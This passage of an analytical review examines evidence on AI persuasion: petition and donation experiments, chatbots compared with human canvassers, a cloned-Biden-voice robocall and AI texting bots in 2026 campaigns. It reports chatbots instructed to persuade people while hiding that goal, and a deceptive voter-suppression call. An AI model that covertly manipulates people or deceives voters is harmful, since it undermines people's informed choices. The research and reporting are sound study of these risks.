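Timing explains much of the remaining difference. In the US presidential experiment, one chatbot moved the Harris vote by about 1.5 points. If a third of that effect lasted a month, as a third of the effect on candidate preference did, 0.5 points would remain. That is almost the same as Kalla and Broockman's average for personal contact, and it would be hard to distinguish from zero in a field experiment. So even with the listener's full attention, a chatbot discussing two well-known candidates would not do much better after a month than an ordinary campaign.

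### How much AI adds

Under the same conditions, AI was about 1.5 times as persuasive as elite debaters and 1.9 times as persuasive as professional canvassers. This is good evidence that AI makes it easier to change beliefs, at least for opinions on policy, in text, soon after the conversation. The comparison doesn't extend to candidates, because nobody in those studies argued about an election. The American results suggest that AI's advantage there is limited, though newer models could do better. The chatbots of 2024 added only about 1.5 points to a presidential candidate's vote, so that would be their whole advantage even over a human persuader who achieved nothing.

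Chatbots and human canvassers probably differ more in cost than in skill. At £140 an hour, a canvasser costs about £33 for a 14-minute conversation, and a model can write the same number of messages for far less. But a campaign still has to get people to take part. The researchers paid listeners about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, and a campaign that doesn't pay has to attract listeners some other way. When Chen and colleagues included the cost of reaching people, chatbots were only modestly cheaper per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning.

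The AI's advantage in skill also depends on people being willing to read long replies. A chatbot that sends short text messages at a human pace would resemble the restricted AI, which only tied with coached debaters. Speech might limit it in the same way, since saying 300 words takes much longer than generating them, though these experiments didn't test voice. In those settings, AI would mostly give a campaign a cheap way to match very good human persuaders. It could out-argue the best people mainly where users already expect several paragraphs at a time, such as in a chatbot's own app.

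## Chatbots that ask for a signature or a donation

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the opinions people report. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people the chance to sign a real petition and donate real money. Although both actions are small, these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether AI makes it easier to change what people do. The effects were large, but the experiments compared a chatbot's appeal with no appeal, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from AI.

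### Real petitions and a real form

The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific and paid them about £12 an hour. Study 1 had 8,000 participants in September 2025 and Study 2 had 9,950 in March 2026, with some people taking part in both. Each study used eight petitions that British charities and campaign groups were running, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one petition.

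Participants first rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. About four in five then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this goal. The models included GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and, in Study 2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Conversations averaged about seven minutes.

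Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. People who said yes could open the petition form, where they had to enter their first and last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization, and click "Sign this petition." They could stop at any point, and only those who finished were counted. This is a much stricter measure than asking people whether they would sign, because each signature went to the real petition and the signers received real emails.

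### What the chatbots achieved

The table shows how much more people did after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Chose the petition's organization over another charity | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Clicks to raise money, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |

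Choosing a charity cost participants nothing in either study, but the choice worked differently. In Study 1, participants could leave the money they had raised with the petition's organization or switch it at the end to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In Study 2, they decided where 25 pence of the researchers' money should go.

Donating cost participants in Study 1 money. They received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could give away any part of it. The persuasive conversation raised the average donation by 8 pence, and by 12 pence among people with the larger bonuses.

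The clicking task was the only one that took sustained effort. Each click raised 3 pence for the organization, so the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7 pence. The increase was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. The chatbots had their clearest effects on acts that took a few seconds or a minute, although the outcomes can't be strictly ranked because they were measured in different units.

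All the models were instructed to get a signature, so the donations and clicks were side effects. A chatbot that asked for money directly might have raised more.

Better persuasion strategies explain at most part of the larger signing effect in Study 2. Both studies included the same prompt telling the model to argue with facts about the issue. This prompt raised signing by about 12 points in Study 1 and 16.2 in Study 2, so roughly 4 of the 7 extra points appeared with the strategy unchanged. Newer models might explain those 4 points, but so might the petitions, since Study 2 replaced two of them.

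Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing and found that the chatbots' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is rough because those experiments differed widely in their petitions and settings, and because the people who talked to the chatbots were paid to take part, which gave the chatbots an advantage.

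### Eight ways to ask

Study 2 compared eight strategies, most of them from research on how to get people to act on what they already think:

- arousing empathy or moral outrage
- helping people plan when, where and how they would sign
- describing them as the sort of person who acts on their values
- leading them through a series of small verbal commitments
- asking them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing
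- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
- letting the model choose from all of these

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning at 21.2 and small commitments at 20.6. Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points. The differences between strategies were larger than chance would usually produce, but even the weakest strategy had about two-thirds the effect of the strongest.

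Planning did well here, despite its mixed record in turnout drives, but it beat the average strategy by only 1.5 points. The task was also easier, because participants could sign as soon as the chat ended, whereas voters may have to remember a plan for days.

The strategies differed much more in their effects on opinions. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were not statistically significant. Giving facts about the issue was the best or nearly the best way to change opinions, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade better when they make more factual claims. This makes it more striking that facts came last at getting signatures.

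The probable explanation is that the people who changed their opinions were mostly not the people who were moved to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues separated participants who had rated their support above 5 on the seven-point scale from everyone else. The rise in signing came mainly from these supporters, while opinions changed mainly among the other participants. Ten more facts about nuclear weapons will do little to change the opinion of someone who already opposes them, but that person may never have seen a petition on the subject or may need a push to fill in the form.

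Supporters also had less room to raise their ratings, but the researchers checked and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. Still, the split was an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the overall effects.

If the split is right, the chatbots mostly mobilized people rather than persuaded them. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested similarly raised the stated likelihood of voting only among their own candidate's supporters. A campaign could use this effect to get signatures from people who already agree but haven't acted, but these results don't suggest that a chatbot can easily get people to sign something they oppose.

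### Are effects on opinions and actions unrelated?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that a method's effect on opinions doesn't predict its effect on behavior. If so, most research on AI persuasion has measured the wrong outcome for anyone worried about behavior. Their main evidence is two correlations, and it is much weaker than the size of the experiments suggests.

The correlations measure whether the chatbot versions that raised support most also raised signing most, so each data point is a version, not a person. Study 1 had 15 versions, made by combining five models with three kinds of prompt, and Study 2 had eight, one for each strategy. The correlation was 0.05 in Study 1 and 0.18 in Study 2, and neither was statistically significant.

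The usual way to find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* points is to convert it to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]

The standard error of *z* is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3). In Study 2, *z* is 0.18 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.69 to 1.06. The last row of the table shows those limits converted back into correlations.

| Study | Data points | Correlation | 95% interval | Smallest significant correlation |
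|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 0.71 |

The strategies that change opinions most could therefore also tend to win the most signatures. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, both studies could easily have missed it. Combining the two estimates only narrows the interval to between −0.37 and 0.51.

The narrow range of signing effects makes it even harder to predict which method will win more signatures. In Study 2, the effects differed by at most 7.5 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate had a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and chance alone would produce about a third of the variation between strategies. In Study 1, each version had only about 430 people, and signing rose by 12 points with issue facts and 13 with randomly chosen prompts. Random error in the estimates also tends to pull a correlation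 toward zero.

The comparison between individual prompts is more convincing, because the researchers randomized the prompts and each comparison includes many people. In Study 1, issue facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts, but didn't raise signing any more than the random prompts did. In Study 2, issue facts raised signing by about 4 points less than the other strategies did. At least for this method, judging by opinions alone would have led to the wrong choice of strategy for getting signatures.

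How much people said they had learned was also more closely related to changes in their opinions than to whether they signed. Across the versions of the chatbot in Study 1, reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with opinion change (interval 0.65 to 0.96) and −0.15 with signing (interval −0.61 to 0.39). The intervals are wide but don't overlap. Part of the difference may arise because people rated both their learning and their support in the same survey, so a chatbot that left them in a generous mood could have raised both ratings.

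Earlier research is divided. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared the effects of 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies. Messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior, and intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. This is important evidence against a general split between effects on attitudes and effects on behavior, although the petition study cites the same article as a case where the two don't always match.

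*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, found something closer to the petition results. Making climate change feel closer increased belief in it the most, writing a letter to a child in the future increased policy support the most, and "doom and gloom" messages increased willingness to share information the most. No intervention got people to do more of an effortful task that paid for tree planting, and about half led people to do less.

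These findings can be compatible if attitudes match behavior better when they relate more closely to the act. Believing in climate change is only loosely related to completing a tedious task to plant trees. Supporting a petition is more closely related to signing it, and intending to sign is closer still. So asking people what they plan to do is probably a better substitute for measuring their behavior than asking their opinion of the cause, though neither would capture everything.

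### Why 19.7 points is not bigger than 0.15

In Study 2, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The two numbers are on different scales, so they don't show that AI changes actions much more than opinions.

Suppose willingness to sign follows a bell curve across people, and anyone above a certain level signs. A chatbot would have to shift everyone's willingness by about 0.5 standard deviations to raise the signing rate from 40% to 60%, but by about 1.3 to raise it from 2% to 22%. The same 20-point increase can therefore represent very different amounts of influence, depending on how many people were already close to signing. A yes-or-no measure can also make a change of opinion look large, as the ballot question did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

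The comparison would still be unfair after converting the units, because the chatbots had instructions to get signatures, not to change ratings of the petition. Participants may also have had views on nuclear weapons or asylum for years, but they had not yet decided whether to fill in this form.

### What the control group leaves out

The control group talked about recycling or sweeteners and then got the chance to sign. The treatment group heard about the cause, talked about it for seven minutes and got a request from the chatbot before reaching the same form. The difference of 12.8 or 19.7 points therefore reflects the combined effect of all of these. A short paragraph from the charity, or a chatbot that asked people to sign without giving reasons, might have produced much of the same difference.

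Asking people whether they intend to do something can change whether they do it. *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts* (Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, 2004) found that this "mere-measurement effect" occurs because people don't see the question as persuasion, and that it weakens once they learn to see it that way. Both groups in the petition survey were asked its final question, so that question can't explain the difference between them. But under the planning and commitment strategies, the chatbot also asked people about their intentions during the conversation, while hiding its purpose.

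The small differences between strategies also suggest that much of the effect came from something they had in common. Appeals as different as outrage, planning and statistics all raised signing by 16 to 24 points. They all involved a fluent model, several minutes of attention to the cause, and a request. Only the fluent model is specific to AI, and separating its effect from the others would take comparison groups that get a plain request or a written appeal.

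The petition experiments show that a chatbot can get many more people to sign when it has their attention, but not that AI is better at this than a person or a leaflet.

### AI against professional fundraisers

The final study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares how well AI and people raise donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants each chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, except for a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

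The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts to explain what individual donations achieve. The canvassers used their own methods and worked for the same pay and prizes as those in the opinion experiments. The median conversation lasted 10 minutes.

| | Effect, as a share of the £1 bonus (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| AI | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |
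| AI's lead | 14.7 | 11.3 to 18.1 |

The bonus was £1, so each percentage point is worth a penny. The AI raised an extra 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised nearly 7.

Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave was only 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher. The comparison of gift sizes is less reliable because the AI and the canvassers may have persuaded different kinds of people to give. Signing is a yes-or-no decision, so the 6-point lead is probably the better guide to how much AI would outperform people at collecting signatures, although nobody has tested that directly.

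The same firm supplied the canvassers for the opinion and donation experiments, so the results can be roughly compared. AI moved opinions 1.9 times as far as the canvassers did and raised 3.2 times as much money. On the face of it, AI has a larger advantage over canvassers in prompting actions than in changing opinions.

The second ratio is very uncertain, however, because the canvassers' effect could have been small or fairly large. With the gap held at 14.7 pence, AI would have raised 2.3 times as much as the canvassers if their true effect was 11.6 pence, and nearly 11 times as much if it was 1.5 pence. The two studies also differed in more than their target. The opinion study used three AI models, while the donation study used only the one that had consistently done best, with a prompt the researchers chose because a similar one had worked in the petition experiments.

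The setting also suited the AI better than the canvassers. They knew the charity well, but typing to strangers online about a one-pound bonus is very different from their normal work, and they again had to type every message from scratch. The researchers didn't repeat their test of a slower, briefer AI, which had lost its advantage in the opinion experiments, so it's unclear whether speed matters as much when the goal is a donation.

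Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods the survey asked about. The gaps were largest for making plans and building commitment, rather than for the facts about impact that the AI's instructions emphasized. The AI may have used methods it hadn't been told to use. But the researchers acknowledge that people who had just given more money might have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

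In September 2026, about four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the estimated gap between them was 1.4 pence (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). A fading effect matters less for a one-off donation than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the money even if the donor's feelings change, but it matters a great deal if the aim is a monthly donation or a habit.

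This is also far from a working fundraising method. Ten minutes of a participant's time cost the researchers about £2, which is more than anyone could donate, and an effect on small donations may not carry over to larger ones.

### Saying yes and following through

Psychologists' research on how to get people to say yes long predates chatbots and is useful for judging these effects. In *Compliance without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) introduced the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request first and a larger one later. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarizes their first experiment, on 156 housewives. The large request, made three days after the first contact, was to let researchers visit the women's homes.

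| First contact | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Answered a few questions about household soaps | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer them but never did | 33.3% |
| Got to know the researcher, with no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

The last group got the large request with nothing before it, so the researchers could separate the effect of the technique from the effect of asking.

The chatbots' small-commitments strategy was a version of this technique, but the chatbots asked only for verbal promises. In the 1966 experiment, promising to do a small favour worked much less well than doing it, though the figures are rough because each group had only around 40 women. A chatbot that first got people to do something small, such as sharing a link, might therefore collect more signatures than one that asked them to agree with a series of statements.

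Later research found smaller effects. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.17 between using the foot-in-the-door technique and getting a yes, even under the best conditions. When about half of people say yes, that is equivalent to a difference of 17 percentage points. Burger and Caputo (2015) report an average correlation of about 0.16 for the low-ball technique, in which someone agrees to a deal before learning everything it requires, though some studies find no effect. The chatbots' 19.7-point effect is therefore in line with what simple scripts have achieved, but the chatbots had an easier comparison because they were tested against a chat about something else rather than a direct request.

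People often agree to a request and then don't carry it out. The best evidence comes from the door-in-the-face technique, in which the requester asks for something so large that people refuse, then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. This reliably gets people to say yes. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the classic 1975 experiment, and 51% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 34% when there was no larger request.

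The door-in-the-face technique has a smaller effect on what people do than on what they agree to do. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, found a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and verbal agreement. For behavior it was 0.052, which was not statistically significant. The University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) reports the main finding correctly but mistakenly gives the larger correlation for behavior. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which drew on more studies, found correlations of 0.14 for agreement and 0.08 for behavior. The correlation for behavior was statistically significant this time, but still only a little over half the one for agreement.

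This makes results based on stated intentions look doubtful, including the finding that an AI voter guide made people more likely to say they would vote. The petition experiments largely avoid the problem because they counted completed forms. But their participants could sign within a minute of agreeing, while someone who agrees to attend a meeting next week has a week to change their mind. That is part of why low-effort actions appeal to anyone trying to influence behavior, and it is also a reason not to expect equally large effects on turnout or volunteering.

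### Better-written petitions on Change.org

Outside the laboratory, AI help with petitions has been much less successful. In 2023, the petition website Change.org added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. The researchers estimate that writers used the tool for more than half of the petitions they could have used it for.

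Petitions became about 50 words longer, from a median of 110, and more similar to each other. Raters judged those written with access to the tool to be clearly better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that reached 10 signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74), a substantial drop given that only about 28% of petitions ever reach that number. The researchers had chosen the share that got a comment within 30 days as their main outcome in advance. It fell by 1.11 points, which was not statistically significant.

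The comparison relies heavily on Australia, so anything unusual there during those ten weeks could distort it. But a check that added New Zealand and India gave similar results. Among 4,553 people who wrote more than one petition, second petitions generally did worse than first ones, and the drop was largest when the writer had gained access to the AI tool in between.

Before the tool arrived, better-written petitions tended to get more support. Afterwards that relationship weakened or even reversed. Good writing may once have been a sign of a committed organizer who would also send the petition to everyone they knew. If so, a tool that improves the writing but not the organizer's effort would make petitions more polished without increasing signatures.

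The tool also differed from the chatbots in the experiments. It wrote text that people had to find for themselves, whereas the chatbots asked each person directly and answered their replies, and participants were paid to spend several minutes with them. Together, the results suggest that persuasive wording alone does little to help someone collect signatures, and that AI could help more by asking people one at a time, provided they are willing to talk to it.

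## AI in actual campaigns: a cloned-voice robocall and texting chatbots

Political operatives have used AI to try to influence both what American voters do and what they believe. In January 2024, a consultant sent thousands of people in New Hampshire a recorded message in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the primary. The robocall needed about half a minute of their attention. In 2026, campaigns in several states texted voters and had a chatbot answer anyone who replied. These chatbots mostly tried to influence beliefs, which required a conversation.

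### The New Hampshire robocall

The primary was on Tuesday, January 23, and Biden's supporters were urging voters to write in his name. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, a political consultant named Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance the Saturday morning before. The acquaintance used voice-cloning software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

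Kramer gave a robocall company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to play the message whether a person or voicemail answered. The calls were due to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, and by 7:12 the company had placed 9,581 of them. The voice called Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters "a bunch of malarkey," using one of Biden's favorite words. It also told people to "save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in November.

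The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state party chair who was helping run the write-in campaign. Kramer said he wanted a New Hampshire number because people would be more likely to pick up. Confused recipients began calling the former chair back within minutes. By Monday morning the former chair had reported the calls to the state attorney general's office, and news organizations were covering them.

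Kramer had told his acquaintance that nobody could trace the calls, because the caller ID was false. By the end of January, the phone industry's tracing group had identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that put many of the calls on the network. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo settled for $1 million, half of what the agency had first proposed, and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

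New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. A court later ordered him to pay $22,500 in a civil case.

The FCC's $6 million fine was for the false caller ID, not the cloned voice. The law it applied forbids misleading caller ID when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm, whatever the content of the message. The agency treated the imitation of Biden as further evidence of that intent. In a separate ruling in February 2024, it confirmed that existing limits on calls with artificial or prerecorded voices also cover AI-generated voices.

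Nobody appears to have measured whether the calls lowered turnout. The FCC didn't need to, because it had to prove only that Kramer meant to deceive people, not that anyone had acted on the lie. An effect would also have been hard to detect, because Kramer chose whom to call and the people on his list already differed from other voters. Even a randomized experiment, with 9,581 people called and as many not called, could reliably detect only drops of about 2 percentage points or more. Ordinary prerecorded calls change turnout by a small fraction of that.

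### What the cloned voice added

Most of this operation would have worked without AI. Kramer needed a voter list, a company to place the calls, a false caller ID and a script. The people behind the Canadian robocalls of 2011 allegedly did something similar with ordinary recordings.

The AI quickly supplied a well-known voice for about 1.6 cents per call. Kramer could have hired an impressionist, but he would have had to find a good one who was available that weekend and willing to do it. So AI made a small part of the job easier.

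The cloned voice probably mattered more here than it would have in a message about a false polling place. Any official-sounding stranger can tell people that their polling place has moved, but "save your vote" is strange advice that a Biden supporter might follow only if it came from Biden. Voice cloning should help most with instructions that people would accept only from a particular person, such as a candidate, a pastor or a relative.

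A famous voice also makes a deception easier to notice. Reporters covered the calls the next morning, so many recipients had a day to learn that the message was fake. The false caller ID also made exposure more likely, because people who called back reached someone with a strong reason to reveal the trick. A dull recording about a changed polling place might have gone unnoticed until the polls closed.

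Researchers could measure the effect of the voice without deceiving anyone about the election. A politician could agree to have their voice cloned, and a campaign could randomly assign voters to hear the same truthful reminder to vote in that voice or in a stranger's. Comparing turnout between the two groups would show how much the voice matters, at least for messages that encourage people to vote.

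*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists automated voter suppression among the uses of generative AI already seen in elections, and includes the New Hampshire call as an example. That call was only loosely "automated". AI produced the voice, but a person wrote the script and chose the targets, and the robocall company used equipment it already had.

### Texting with voters in 2026

The texting systems rely on AI much more. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports for NPR that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. According to Deseret News (2026), Convos trains its chatbots entirely on material such as a candidate's website, past remarks and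 favorite talking points.

Most of the companies' clients don't want publicity, so it is hard to know how many campaigns used such systems. Convos told Javaid that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. People in the industry said Republicans were adopting the technology faster than Democrats.

But the users identified by name include Democrats and their allies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". The largest deployment with published figures supported Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court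 Election* (2026), a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided.

Just over 10,000 of them replied, or about 0.9%. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, another texting company, told Javaid that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one per hundred texts, which at first looks inconsistent with that response rate.

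Both could be true if each person got several texts. At five texts each, 2.5 million texts would reach 500,000 people, and 25,000 conversations would equal 5% of that number. Some people who responded may only have asked the sender to stop. The figures also come from companies and groups with an interest in making the technology look successful.

Santalucia said that 10% to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts, and a few talk to the bot for hours. If 5% to 10% of people reply, only 0.5% to 2% of those contacted exchange ten or more texts. At Wisconsin's reply rate, the share would be 0.1% to 0.2%.

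AI still saves a campaign a lot of work. Volunteers would need more than 4,000 hours to hold 25,000 conversations of ten minutes each. Most were probably shorter, but few local campaigns could spare even a quarter of that time. Convos also promises a reply within 30 seconds in any language.

### To persuade, to mobilize or to listen

The companies and campaigns describe the purpose of these conversations differently. According to Deseret News, Carroll hopes they will win support for the candidate. Defend Our Courts said it wanted to help voters "make an informed decision," but it texted undecided voters messages favoring Taylor, so its goal was persuasion. Parsi told CBS News that he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to," and Santalucia also emphasized listening. Turnout came up less often. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that AI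 texting might help with turnout, but she doubted that AI should be used to rescue a channel people already hate.

The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. A chatbot that asks friendly questions could learn whom people support without anyone noticing, which would help campaigns both mobilize and demobilize voters. But the information covers only the small group who reply, and they are probably more interested in politics than everyone else.

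A message's main effect can also differ from its purpose. The Wisconsin text offered to answer questions "before you head to the polls on Tuesday," so it also reminded people to vote. In quieter elections, texts from strangers raise turnout by an average of 0.58 percentage points. If this text had the same effect, it brought out about 6,400 extra voters, most of whom never talked to the bot.

That might not have helped Taylor much. If the undecided voters who turned out split evenly, the extra votes canceled out. If they favored Taylor by 60 to 40, the margin grew by about 1,300 votes. By comparison, if the chatbot converted 5% of the 10,000 people who replied, it moved the margin by 1,000. If it converted 5% of only those who stayed for a long conversation, it moved the margin by 100 to 200. Taylor won easily, so none of these shifts would have changed the result, and we can't tell from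 the win whether the texts worked.

The chatbots could also mislead voters by accident. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, an article for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Bayar (2026) warns that they may give false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A bot that gets an early-voting deadline wrong could keep someone from voting even though the campaign wants their vote.

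California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. The Wisconsin bot identified itself as one. Such rules may do little to protect people who go on to talk with a bot. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether a chatbot presented itself as a person or an AI, and found no difference in how far it moved opinion. But a disclosure might make people less likely to reply, which the experiment couldn't measure because the researchers paid people to take part.

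### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who worked on the *Science* study of chatbot persuasion, argues that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. If so, the most useful thing to know about an influence campaign is how many people pay attention to it.

The evidence on persuasiveness fits this. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, but by less than a factor of two. The same is true of the best petition appeal compared with the weakest, and probably of the best political ad compared with the average one.

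Exposure varies by much larger factors. The Wisconsin text went to more than 100 people for every call made in New Hampshire, but only one recipient in 110 replied. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness would double its effect on the people who talk to it, while raising the reply rate from 1% to 10% would multiply the campaign's total effect by ten, if the new participants were as persuadable as the old ones.

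Exposure and persuasiveness aren't fully separate. A chatbot that people enjoy talking to will hold their attention longer, and a better opening question may get more replies. AI could therefore increase exposure, particularly if companies test thousands of openings and keep the ones that work. But a better opening can't do much to reach people who delete political texts without reading them.

Tappin's argument also makes single low-effort actions look more worrying, because a message that works in 20 seconds can affect many of the people it reaches, while one that needs a ten-minute conversation loses nearly all of them. But a sender can reach people for 20 seconds without AI.

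### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues based their cost comparison on survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which chatbots argued about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbots were no more persuasive than a three-minute video or real campaign ads. In the first experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later.

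The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations. When they offered $1 to anyone who took part, 8,253 people saw the ad and 102 started a conversation. They also worked out what it would cost to recruit people through Prolific.

| Method | Cost per conversation or ad view | Estimated cost per person persuaded |
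|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube ads that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

To get the chatbot figures, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after a month. They counted anyone who typed at least one message as having had a conversation, although the median participant in the experiments took four turns. With the $1 payment, only 73 people typed a second message. Someone who leaves after one message is probably persuaded less than someone who stays.

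The YouTube figure depends on a much harsher assumption. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of this kind of ad's survey effect would remain in the real world. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the ads but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

The calculation is simple enough to redo with other assumptions. An ad costs 5 cents to show and has a survey effect of 5 percentage points. If a share *x* of that effect survives, the cost per persuaded person is

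$0.05 ÷ (0.05 × *x*) = $1 ÷ *x*

At 1%, that is $100, and at 2%, it is $50, about the same as the cheapest chatbot. At the experts' median of 14%, ads cost about $7, far less than the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per person.

So the estimate doesn't establish that AI makes persuasion cheaper. Chen and colleagues rightly call it a bounding exercise. Even with assumptions that strongly favor the chatbot, it costs between half and three-quarters as much as advertising. The researchers used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a model whose lasting effect was twice as large would still cost $24 to $37 per person persuaded, which is more than ads would cost if they kept 5% of their effect. The estimates also cover only support for a policy, and winning a vote for a presidential candidate would probably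 cost more by either method.

Ads can also reach far more people. A month of YouTube ads could reach an estimated 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even talking to all of them would persuade only about 5,500.

The comparison with Meta is closer than this suggests. Of those who saw the $1 offer, 0.9% replied with two or more messages, almost exactly the reply rate in Wisconsin. At that rate, showing the offer to a million people would persuade about 440, compared with 500 for a million YouTube viewers. A chatbot with its full laboratory effect does about as well per person reached as an ad with 1% of its laboratory effect, because nearly everyone drops out before the conversation starts.

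### A recorded call against a conversation

To compare the two deployments in the same way, suppose one campaign places a recorded call to 100,000 people and another texts 100,000 people an invitation to talk with a chatbot.

Suppose also, as a guess, that a fifth of the people called hear at least 20 seconds of the message, live or on voicemail. That gives 20,000 listeners. In New Hampshire, 20 seconds would have been just about long enough to hear the instruction to save one's vote. For the chatbot, an exchange of ten or more texts can count as a ten-minute conversation. The number of these conversations depends on how many people reply and how many of them keep texting.

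For the two campaigns to affect the same number of people, the effect of a conversation has to be larger by this factor:

people who hear the message ÷ people who hold a conversation

The table's last column compares votes rather than people. It uses the average effect of prerecorded calls on turnout, an increase of 0.156 percentage points, or 156 extra voters per 100,000 people called. If 80% of those voters favor the sender's side, they add 94 votes to its margin. Converting an opposing voter changes the margin by 2 votes, so the chatbot has to convert 47 people to match the calls.

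| People who reply | Of those, people who keep going | Ten-minute conversations | How many times the effect of the recorded message each needs | Conversion rate needed to match the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 10% | 90 | 222 | 52% |
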